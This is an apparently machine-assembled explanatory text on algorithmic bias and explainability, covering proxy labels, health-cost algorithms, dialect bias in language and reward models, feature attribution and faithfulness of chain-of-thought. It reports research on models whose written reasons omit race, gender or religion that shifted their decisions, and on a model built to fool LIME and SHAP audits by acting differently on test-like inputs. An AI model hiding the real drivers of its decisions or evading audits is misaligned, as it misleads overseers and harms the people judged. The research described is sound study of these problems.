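The model with the proxy rejects all the qualified applicants from B, whereas the managers rejected 60 per cent of them, because a cut-off turns a lower chance into certain rejection. Ranking the applicants doesn't solve this. The managers hired 480 people, and if the employer fills the same number of places from the top of the list, 400 go to A and 80 to B, half as many as B got before.

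A developer who tests both models on held-back files will also choose the wrong one, because the test measures how often each model agrees with the managers. The model with the proxy differs from them on 80 applicants from A and 160 from B, so it is 88 per cent accurate by this measure. The other model differs on 80 and 240, so it is 84 per cent accurate.

Removing the proxy works so well here only because the files accurately record who was qualified. If the same managers also wrote the assessments of skill, their bias would remain in the features. Developers can instead reweight the record before training, but they first need some idea of how wrong the old decisions were.

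To recognise this problem, an investigator should ask what event produced the label. "Hired" and "investigation worthy" record an official's decision, while "repaid" records what the person did afterwards. If the label is an official's decision, new assessors can regrade a sample of the old files without seeing the names. The sample has to include rejected applicants. In the invented record, everyone the managers hired was qualified, so checking only the hires' performance would find nothing wrong.

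### An outcome that stands in for the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, and commercial algorithms help to decide who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, along with patients' later health records. The algorithm did not use race as an input. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White ones. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for patients above the 55th percentile.

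The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and care for White patients $34,059. But at the score for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

Cost understated Black patients' needs because they received less care than white patients for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get transport or time off work, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

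The team then trained three new models on the same patients, with the same procedure and without race, changing only the label.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

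Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The resulting model is worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's stated purpose.

In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation relied on illnesses that the hospital recorded after the score, which would not have been available to any algorithm, so the 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

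The doctors who made the enrolment decisions corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84 per cent.

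No test against the original label would have found this fault, because the scores predicted cost equally well for both groups. Finding it requires comparing the groups at the same score on a second outcome that is closer to the purpose of the decision. For a hiring tool trained on supervisors' ratings, the second outcome might be sales or error rates, as long as the same supervisors did not decide who got the easy customers.

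### People missing from the data

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst system misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, links this gap to the lack of Black and female faces in the training data. That lack has social causes, including who works in computer science departments and where research opportunities are.

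In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that the three companies had quickly reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the original test had not covered, misclassified 31 per cent of these women. The same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. Algorithms developed in Asia showed no such dramatic gap between Asian and white faces, which is what we would expect if the training photographs were the cause.

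Better data can therefore reduce this kind of gap. But a system that recognises everyone equally well is also better at surveillance, and much of the criticism of face recognition has moved on to whether police should use it at all.

Data can leave people out even when it does not seem to be about people. Stinson recounts Kate Crawford's example of Street Bump, an app that detected potholes during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, so potholes there were more likely to enter the data.

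Retraining the model several times with increasing numbers of files from a group is more informative than counting the group's files, because a large number of files can still be unrepresentative, as Amsterdam's were. If the model's errors on that group keep falling, missing data are probably part of the cause. The direction of the errors is another clue, because prejudiced labels push a group's results one way, whereas a model with too few examples often makes more mistakes in both directions.

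### Annotators and the categories they apply

Some labels exist only because somebody read a text and judged it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three people to judge web texts in African American English, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. All three were native speakers who had studied linguistics. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

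kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each call 80 per cent of texts acceptable would agree on 68 per cent by chance, so an actual agreement of 80 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.375. The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written the text, 0.19 on whether a language model should produce such a text, and −0.02, no better than chance, on whether it contained a harmful stereotype. Hiring annotators from the group concerned is sensible but doesn't produce one correct answer, and a single annotator's label depends heavily on who that annotator is.

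Raters from outside a community can also cause problems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive. It also notes that developers rarely document who rated the answers used in post-training.

Language models now do much of this annotation, and they have similar faults. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 35 short texts, each written in both standard and African American English with the same content. On average, the models labelled the African American English versions as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often. All 19 models were more likely to label those versions as angry, and 18 were more likely to label them as toxic. The texts were few and written for the test, so the size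 of the gap may be different for real writing. Still, a company that trained a screening tool on such labels would put applicants who write in African American English at a disadvantage.

The category "professional tone" is part of the problem. Törnberg argues that nothing in the grammar of African American English justifies a lower rating for professional tone. But most people use "professional" to mean conformity with office conventions, which favour standard English. An annotator could apply the word exactly as colleagues do and still mark down every speaker of the dialect. Retraining the annotators would not fix this; the employer would have to replace the category with a measure of something the job requires, such as instructions a customer can follow.

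The usual quality check, which compares a small sample of labels with human judgements, is unlikely to reveal any of this. A better check is to mix matched texts into the annotators' work, with the same message in two dialects or under two names, and see whether the labels differ.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences a year. The police have 100 patrols, and each patrol records five offences a year wherever it works. For historical reasons, 60 patrols work in the first district and 40 in the second, so the police record 300 offences in the first and 200 in the second. A system that assigns patrols in proportion to recorded offences will keep this split. The police will then record the same numbers the next year, which will seem to confirm that the split was right, and collecting more years of data will not correct the mistake.

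The gap in recorded crime widens if the police move ten patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime. The split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20. After four moves the second district has no patrols and no recorded crime, though it still has 1,000 offences a year.

Real loops should be weaker than this one, because victims report many crimes themselves. But as Obermeyer and colleagues observe, policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects the closer scrutiny of some groups.

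A similar problem occurs in lending, although the error may not grow. If a bank wrongly refuses everyone from a certain neighbourhood, it cannot discover the mistake from its own records, because they don't show whether those people would have repaid.

An investigator should suspect a loop whenever the decision affects which outcomes get recorded. Sometimes dividing the recorded outcomes by the effort made to find them is enough. In the example, each patrol records five offences in either district, so the difference disappears. Where that is not possible, the organisation can make a small random share of its decisions without using the score. For example, a city could investigate a few randomly chosen benefit claims and compare how often it finds problems in those and in flagged claims. Some of these investigations will burden people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

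### Web text and human ratings

A language model has no single label that an investigator could check. In pre-training it learns which words tend to follow which, whatever the reason. If 80 of every 100 sentences about a nurse continue with "she", the best prediction gives "she" a probability of about 0.8. A model that always writes the likeliest word will then write "she" every time, the same jump that the cut-off produced in the hiring record. Such associations existed before chatbots. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a 2017 study of systems that represent each word as a list of numbers, in which men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names to words about family.

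Developers filter web text before training, and the filters change whose language the model learns from. Deas and colleagues examined 12 large collections of training text and found African American English in 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents, except in one collection restricted to educational material, where the share was lower. One of the collections, C4, has versions filtered with and without a list of blocked words. By their counts, the blocklist removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that a classifier had identified as African American English. Most of the 16 automatic filters they also tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

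Native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents the classifier had picked out, and many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The true share is therefore probably even smaller. The documents that do contain the dialect are also an odd sample of it, with song lyrics and even posts from corporate social media accounts.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, measured what models had learned from such text. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English, so that one version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives coming next. The association of an adjective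 x with the dialect is

q(x) = average over all pairs of log[P(x | dialect version)/P(x | standard version)]

A positive value means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, because in real life people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

The researchers tested 12 model versions, up to GPT-4. In three older model families, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had also chosen for Black Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave only positive adjectives. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who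 used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. Because real courts do not decide cases this way, these percentages are evidence of an association but do not predict verdicts.

Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and texts full of errors to test whether the models simply mark down unusual or careless English. They concluded that neither possibility adequately explained the result.

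Training with human feedback improved what the models said about race when asked directly, but did not clearly improve their associations with African American English. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models openly associated with African Americans averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The adjectives associated with the dialect averaged −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers remove open racism because they know about it, while the common sets of rated examples contain nothing that would teach a model to treat dialects equally. This is plausible, but they tested only one pair of models.

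The ratings can also add a bias. Developers often train a reward model to imitate the raters, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on questions and answers that a program had translated into African American English. The models' agreement with the preferred answers fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One reward model scored a refusal higher when someone asked for a partner's phone PIN in standard English, but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher when the question was in the dialect.

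All 17 reward models also scored the standard versions higher than the translated ones. With texts that people had written, six models favoured standard English, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no clear preference. Clumsy machine translation therefore probably caused some of the apparent prejudice.

Later language models still penalise African American English. All 19 models that Törnberg tested in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated people who wrote in the dialect as less hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. When the test used names instead, all 19 rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 and 8 points respectively. Like Gaebler and colleagues, Törnberg suspects that post-training is the cause. It may have overcorrected the bias that auditors can most easily check, but Törnberg did not compare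 the models before and after post-training. Any correction was also narrow, since 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

Side-by-side comparison affects dialect bias as well as name bias, but perhaps in the opposite direction. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when both versions were presented together, although further tests on other Llama models did not show this consistently. By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked identical files as equal when only the names differed, and identified the task as a fairness test. Models may therefore identify a pair of names as a test of bias but not a pair of dialects, though the evidence is only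 suggestive because the two teams used different models.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried a direct correction, training a model to give the dialect version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it was given two.

A developer can locate this kind of bias by running the same matched-pair test before and after post-training. Employers usually have access only to the finished model, but they can still test more than names by rewriting a sample of cover letters in the dialects their applicants use while keeping the content the same.

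### Whether the bias is only in the data

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that such systems "are biased when data is biased". He said the tool had learned from photographs of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru and others objected, and the argument became bitter. Stinson starts from this dispute to ask whether an algorithm itself can be biased.

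LeCun's position has good evidence behind it. Face analysis improved after companies changed their products in response to *Gender Shades*, and the health algorithm needed a new label but no new statistical method. But the Obama example suggests that the data are not the only cause. By LeCun's account, the training photographs were mainly of white people, yet the tool made everyone look white. The data explain why the tool tended to produce white faces. It did so for everyone because its design returns one likely face for each blur and discards the less likely ones, just as the cut-off of 0.5 turned a 40 per cent chance of being hired into none.

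Some cases involve no training data. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. The boards had not hired enough teachers, so the children at the end of the alphabet, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In the United States, 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. The list of names was accurate, so the boards could not have prevented the disparity by correcting the data, but they could have assigned the children in random order.

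Britain's exam grades in 2020 are a less clear-cut example. After the exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator used a formula to adjust the grades teachers had given. Students at state schools tended to lose by it, while those at private schools were more likely to gain. The formula relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, where past results are a poor guide. This was statistically defensible, but it predictably favoured private schools because they had more small classes.

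The way people use a finished model can also produce a difference. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small language models identical candidates and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Women received lower recommendations when the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", as did non-White candidates when it called for "seamless cultural fit". The profiles stated gender or race outright, which real applications seldom do, so the effect in practice may be smaller. But the employer wrote the advertisement, and changing the training data would not have shown the employer that the wording was a problem.

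In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) extends the point to systems that connect people or places. A route planner that minimises travel time can divert customers away from a neighbourhood's shops even if its map and traffic data are perfect. The harm comes from what the designers chose to optimise, combined with the street layout.

Bias can come from design choices as well as from data. The hospital's records contained both costs and illnesses, and somebody chose to predict costs. Part of the dispute is about words, since we can call that choice a fault in the data or a fault in the design. An investigator needs to know which change would remove the difference, and can find out only by varying one thing at a time, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the label. Stinson cautions that finding bias in a dataset does not show whether the people who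 collected it acted irresponsibly.

### Accurate records of an unjust situation

In the health case, cost was a bad measure of need because of the injustice, and a better measure removed most of the bias. Sometimes no better measure exists. The lender whose applicants differ in wealth because of past discrimination, for example, may already have a perfectly accurate record of who repaid.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that the usual fairness measures miss such cases because they assess only how a system distributes goods such as loans or correct predictions. The paper draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that much injustice arises when institutions and ordinary market behaviour combine to limit some people's options. Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a single mother on low pay in a city where a technology company has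 driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan, and the lender's algorithm, which the same company helped to supply, satisfies a recognised fairness measure. She gets the maximum amount but still can't afford to live in the city, and she is now in debt.

Every figure in Mandy's file could be correct, and an audit of the algorithm would find no difference between groups. Kasirzadeh concludes that a fair allocation has little moral weight while the source of the injustice remains. This seems too strong. If the lender had rejected Mandy because of her sex, she would have had a real complaint regardless of what was happening to rents, and a fairness test could have detected the discrimination. But the example does show that the test doesn't measure whether the loan is good for her.

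An investigator can recognise such a case by asking whether the difference would remain if the label measured exactly what the decision is about. If it would, the organisation has to decide whether to keep acting on the prediction in the same way. For example, a lender could offer smaller first loans to applicants with little credit history, which would give them a chance to build one.

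## Finding out why the system decided as it did

A rejected applicant, or an official who has to defend the rejection, needs to know which facts in the applicant's file produced the result and whether any of them indicated group membership. Tracing a difference in outcomes to the data doesn't show this, because it explains a pattern across many files.

### Secrecy, missing skill and sheer size

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or public body may keep its system secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to read it. The learned model may also be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even its developers cannot follow it.

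The owner of a system can end secrecy by handing over the code, the data and the model, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports, and a court can order an owner to do so. An expert can help people who lack the skill to understand what is disclosed. Disclosure and expertise don't help much with a language model that has billions of weights, because no single weight stands for "years of experience". Someone could check every multiplication that led to a rejection and still be unable to explain the rejection in words.

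Chesterman makes a similar division in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* and argues that only the last kind of opacity, where nobody can follow the system, is new to the law, since judges already deal with trade secrets and call on experts. For such systems, Chesterman suggests looking for new forms of explanation, accepting that some decisions have none, or keeping machines out of some decisions.

An owner may blame complexity when the real obstacle is secrecy, so it helps to find out which one is present. In a Wisconsin case that Chesterman describes, a trial judge ruled out probation because the COMPAS software rated the defendant likely to reoffend. The defendant could not examine how the score was calculated because the software was proprietary. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that other factors supported it. It required future scores to come with a written notice warning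 judges that the software is proprietary and has limited accuracy, but this still leaves the calculation secret.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should avoid the problem by building models people can read. Rudin reasons that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. When the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age and earlier offences, a readable model is often about as accurate as a complicated one.

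Rudin's best-known example is a rule that a computer learned from the Broward County records. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that the rule is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it without a computer and object that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences.

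Reading the rule does not show whether the police recorded offences more thoroughly in some districts than in others. Likewise, Smart Check's readable curves could not show whether the caseworkers' labels reflected prejudice.

Rudin's argument is also weaker for text and images, which aren't organized into meaningful columns. An employer could use a language model only to extract facts from each résumé, such as years of experience, and then apply a readable rule to those facts. The employer would still have to test the extraction for bias.

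A decision rule can be unfair because it is too simple. For example, a rule that accepts everyone with a degree and no one else rejects good applicants without degrees, most of whom may come from a poorer group. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that, under their assumptions, any such simplified rule has a more detailed alternative that is both more accurate and better for the disadvantaged group.

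People may also make poor use of a model they can read. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had participants estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output. But participants who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. Readability therefore helps an auditor who has time to study the model more than it helps a caseworker with many cases waiting.

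### Dividing a score among the facts

Feature attribution divides each score from a complicated model among the facts in the file, without changing the model. Its most popular form uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

Suppose a hiring system scores an applicant 0.3 when given neither her experience nor her postcode, 0.5 when given only her experience, 0.2 when given only her postcode, and 0.3 when given both. How much each fact changes the score depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

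| Order | Experience adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, then postcode | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Postcode, then experience | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The contributions of the applicant's experience and postcode add up to zero, which is the difference between her score with both facts and her score with neither. Her final score looks like that of an applicant about whom the system has no information, but the attribution shows that her postcode cancelled out her experience.

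With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v is the score the system gives when it has only the features in that set. Smart Check's 15 features form 32,768 sets, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. Rotterdam's 315 inputs form more than 10⁹⁴, so programs have to use samples or shortcuts for systems that large.

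The −0.15 shows that the postcode is the problem but not what the postcode stands for, which might be ethnicity, income or distance from the office. It also doesn't show why the system learned to penalise it. Past managers may have rejected people from that area out of prejudice, or employers may have recorded that staff with long commutes soon left. Either history could produce the same −0.15, so an investigator has to examine the training labels to distinguish them.

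Whoever runs the calculation must also decide what "not knowing" a fact means. Suppose a system uses only postcode. Half the applicants live in an area where everyone belongs to an ethnic minority, and they score 0.2. The rest, none of whom belong to the minority, score 0.4, so the average is 0.3. For an applicant from the minority area, one common program replaces each unknown fact with that of a random applicant. It attributes −0.1 to postcode and nothing to ethnicity, which correctly reflects that the system uses only postcode. Another program draws the replacement only from applicants who share the facts already known. It attributes −0.05 to each, because ethnicity reveals the postcode. A company could therefore truthfully report that ethnicity contributed nothing, even if an auditor had truthfully reported that it accounted for half of the difference from the average.

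LIME, another widely used method, has the model score many slightly altered copies of a file and fits a simple formula to the results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a formula is meant to predict how the complicated model behaves on similar files. The altered copies often combine facts in ways that no real person's file would, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that decided by race on real files but by an irrelevant feature on files that looked artificial. The explanations mostly pointed to the irrelevant feature. Chesterman mentions a similar trick outside AI, the Volkswagen software that cheated regulators' emissions tests. An auditor who suspects this kind of deception should test the model with altered files that look real.

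### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what would have had to be different, for instance that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been £14,000 higher. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 to compute it by searching for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered file's score, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d is the distance between the altered file and the real one, x. The search raises λ until the altered file's score is close enough to the required score. The distance divides each change by the typical spread of that feature among applicants, so that changes in pounds and years are comparable.

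Suppose the score is 0.01 for every £1,000 of income plus 0.04 for every year in the current job, and the bank approves applicants who score at least 0.50. An applicant who earns £28,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 0.36. She would have passed with £14,000 more income or 3.5 more years in the job. The explanation gives whichever change is the shorter distance, measured by dividing each change by the typical spread for that factor. If the typical spread is £10,000 for income and five years for time in the job, the distances are 1.4 and 0.7, so the explanation mentions time in the job. If the typical spread for time in the job is only two years, its distance rises to 1.75, and the explanation mentions income instead. Both statements are true of the model, so an organisation that chooses the measure of distance has some choice over what it tells people.

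Whether a counterfactual explanation can reveal bias depends on which facts the search may alter. Developers often exclude facts that applicants cannot easily change, which makes sense if the aim is to give advice. But if postcode is excluded, it will never appear in the explanation, even when a different postcode alone would have led to approval. An investigator should therefore alter the suspected proxy directly and leave everything else as it was. This matched-pair test on a single file can establish that the proxy changed this person's result.

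The same approach works on a language model, but the tester has to run each version of the prompt many times because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in another, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The investigating model traced the error to the names of the function's inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

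Such an investigation cost one to two dollars, so an employer could afford to run one on a puzzling rejection. Karvonen and colleagues trust only the measured effects of the edits, and warn that many of the explanations the investigating model writes afterwards are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

### What a language model writes about its reasons

Language models can also produce reasons in plain English. Many write out steps before answering, known as a chain of thought, and an employer might keep this text as its record of why it rejected an applicant. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that causally affected the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. This is a demanding standard, and a text can be entirely plausible without meeting it.

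Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this in hiring. They gave models real IT résumés, changing the names and pronouns to suggest the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

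With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models, whose weights anyone can download. Then the researchers made the context more realistic by adding Meta's name, the job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had to answer only "yes" or "no", developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Karvonen and Marks put the largest gaps at about 12 points, although some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

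The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was the cause, but deleting it left gaps of similar size. They also could not predict which prompts would be safe. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap that the Meta text had produced, but the gap came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer that tests an anti-bias instruction on a bare prompt therefore knows little about how the instruction will work alongside its own job advertisement.

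Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any of the conditions with significant bias. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its reasoning mode, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. They also found no acknowledgment in the reasoning that identity had affected the decision.

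A model assessed the same résumé, which described a long career in government and military IT, under two names. When the name was Tamika Williams, it wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same background against the candidate and recommended rejection. Each reason is sensible, so a manager would find nothing wrong with either text alone and could see the bias only by comparing the two.

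These experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real recruiters use. The gaps may be larger or smaller in practice, but their absence from the reasoning does not depend on their exact size.

A rationale can also repeat the applicant's own wording. Besides salaries, Keita and colleagues studied the short recommendations that models wrote for each candidate. The models used more adjectives about warmth and fewer about drive and competence for female versions of a candidate. But the difference shrank sharply when the researchers excluded words they had put in the résumés. An auditor who counts adjectives in rationales may therefore be measuring how candidates describe themselves.

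### The 2026 evidence on stated reasons

Newer work has looked for influences that models do not mention, without deciding in advance what they might be. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read sample applications and propose factors that might affect decisions. Their program then produced pairs of applications that differed in one factor and gave them to seven models to decide on hiring, loans and university admissions. The program reported a factor if McNemar's test showed that the factor shifted decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped.

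In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points, without citing these factors. The program also found influences that nobody had specified in advance. Both Gemma models gave more loans to applicants who wrote formally, and one model preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish although the advertisement did not mention languages.

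Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped. One pair of applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. The model treated the debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to apply 40 biases and hide them, and the program detected 34. The findings about individual models are less certain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported biases. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" to mean any systematic influence, and some of the factors may be legitimate. For example, a lender might have a reason to consider English proficiency, but it should be able to state that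 reason.

Of 30 factors that the program reported for the other six models, it reported only three for Grok 4.1 Fast. Another 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and the program excluded the remaining 10 because Grok's answers mentioned them. Grok's answers mentioned demographics far more often than those of the other models. One factor related to race appeared in 67.5 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some answers described a loan applicant's background as irrelevant, while others counted a student's background as an advantage. In university admissions the program found no unmentioned biases in Grok, but Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this to how openly its answers discuss demographics and think that the underlying biases remain. Mentioning a factor makes a bias easier to find, but race may still influence a model's decision when its answer describes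 race as irrelevant.

Other experiments plant a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. The survey in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time, although they were more faithful than comparable models without that training. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A long calculation is hard to get right without writing down the steps, but a model may be able to judge a résumé without them and then produce suitable reasons for its answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest the same explanation for their results.

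Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age and cholesterol. Other models tried to predict the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without)

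If explanations raise accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, they achieve 7 of the possible 25 percentage points of improvement, a gain of 28 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with actual gains of 11 to 37 per cent on this measure. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

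Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. However, such failures were not especially common when protected traits changed. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not.

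The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. Suppose race changes a model's decision in 4 files out of 100. An explanation that leaves out race can still help someone predict the other 96, so it would do well on a test of average usefulness. Stated reasons are therefore useful for learning a model's general criteria, which an employer can check against the requirements of the job, but the absence of race or sex from those reasons is no evidence that neither affected the decision.

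### Looking inside the model

If the written reasons are unreliable, an investigator with access to a language model's weights can examine its computation. As the model processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that if each list is treated as a point in a space, concepts often correspond to directions in that space. For instance, the activations for texts about men lie further along a certain direction than those for texts about women.

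Karvonen and Marks used this to change the models instead of instructing them. For each layer, they averaged the activations for texts about one group and for texts about the other, and took the difference, after some rescaling, as the direction u for race or gender. They then found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they replaced each activation v with

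v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

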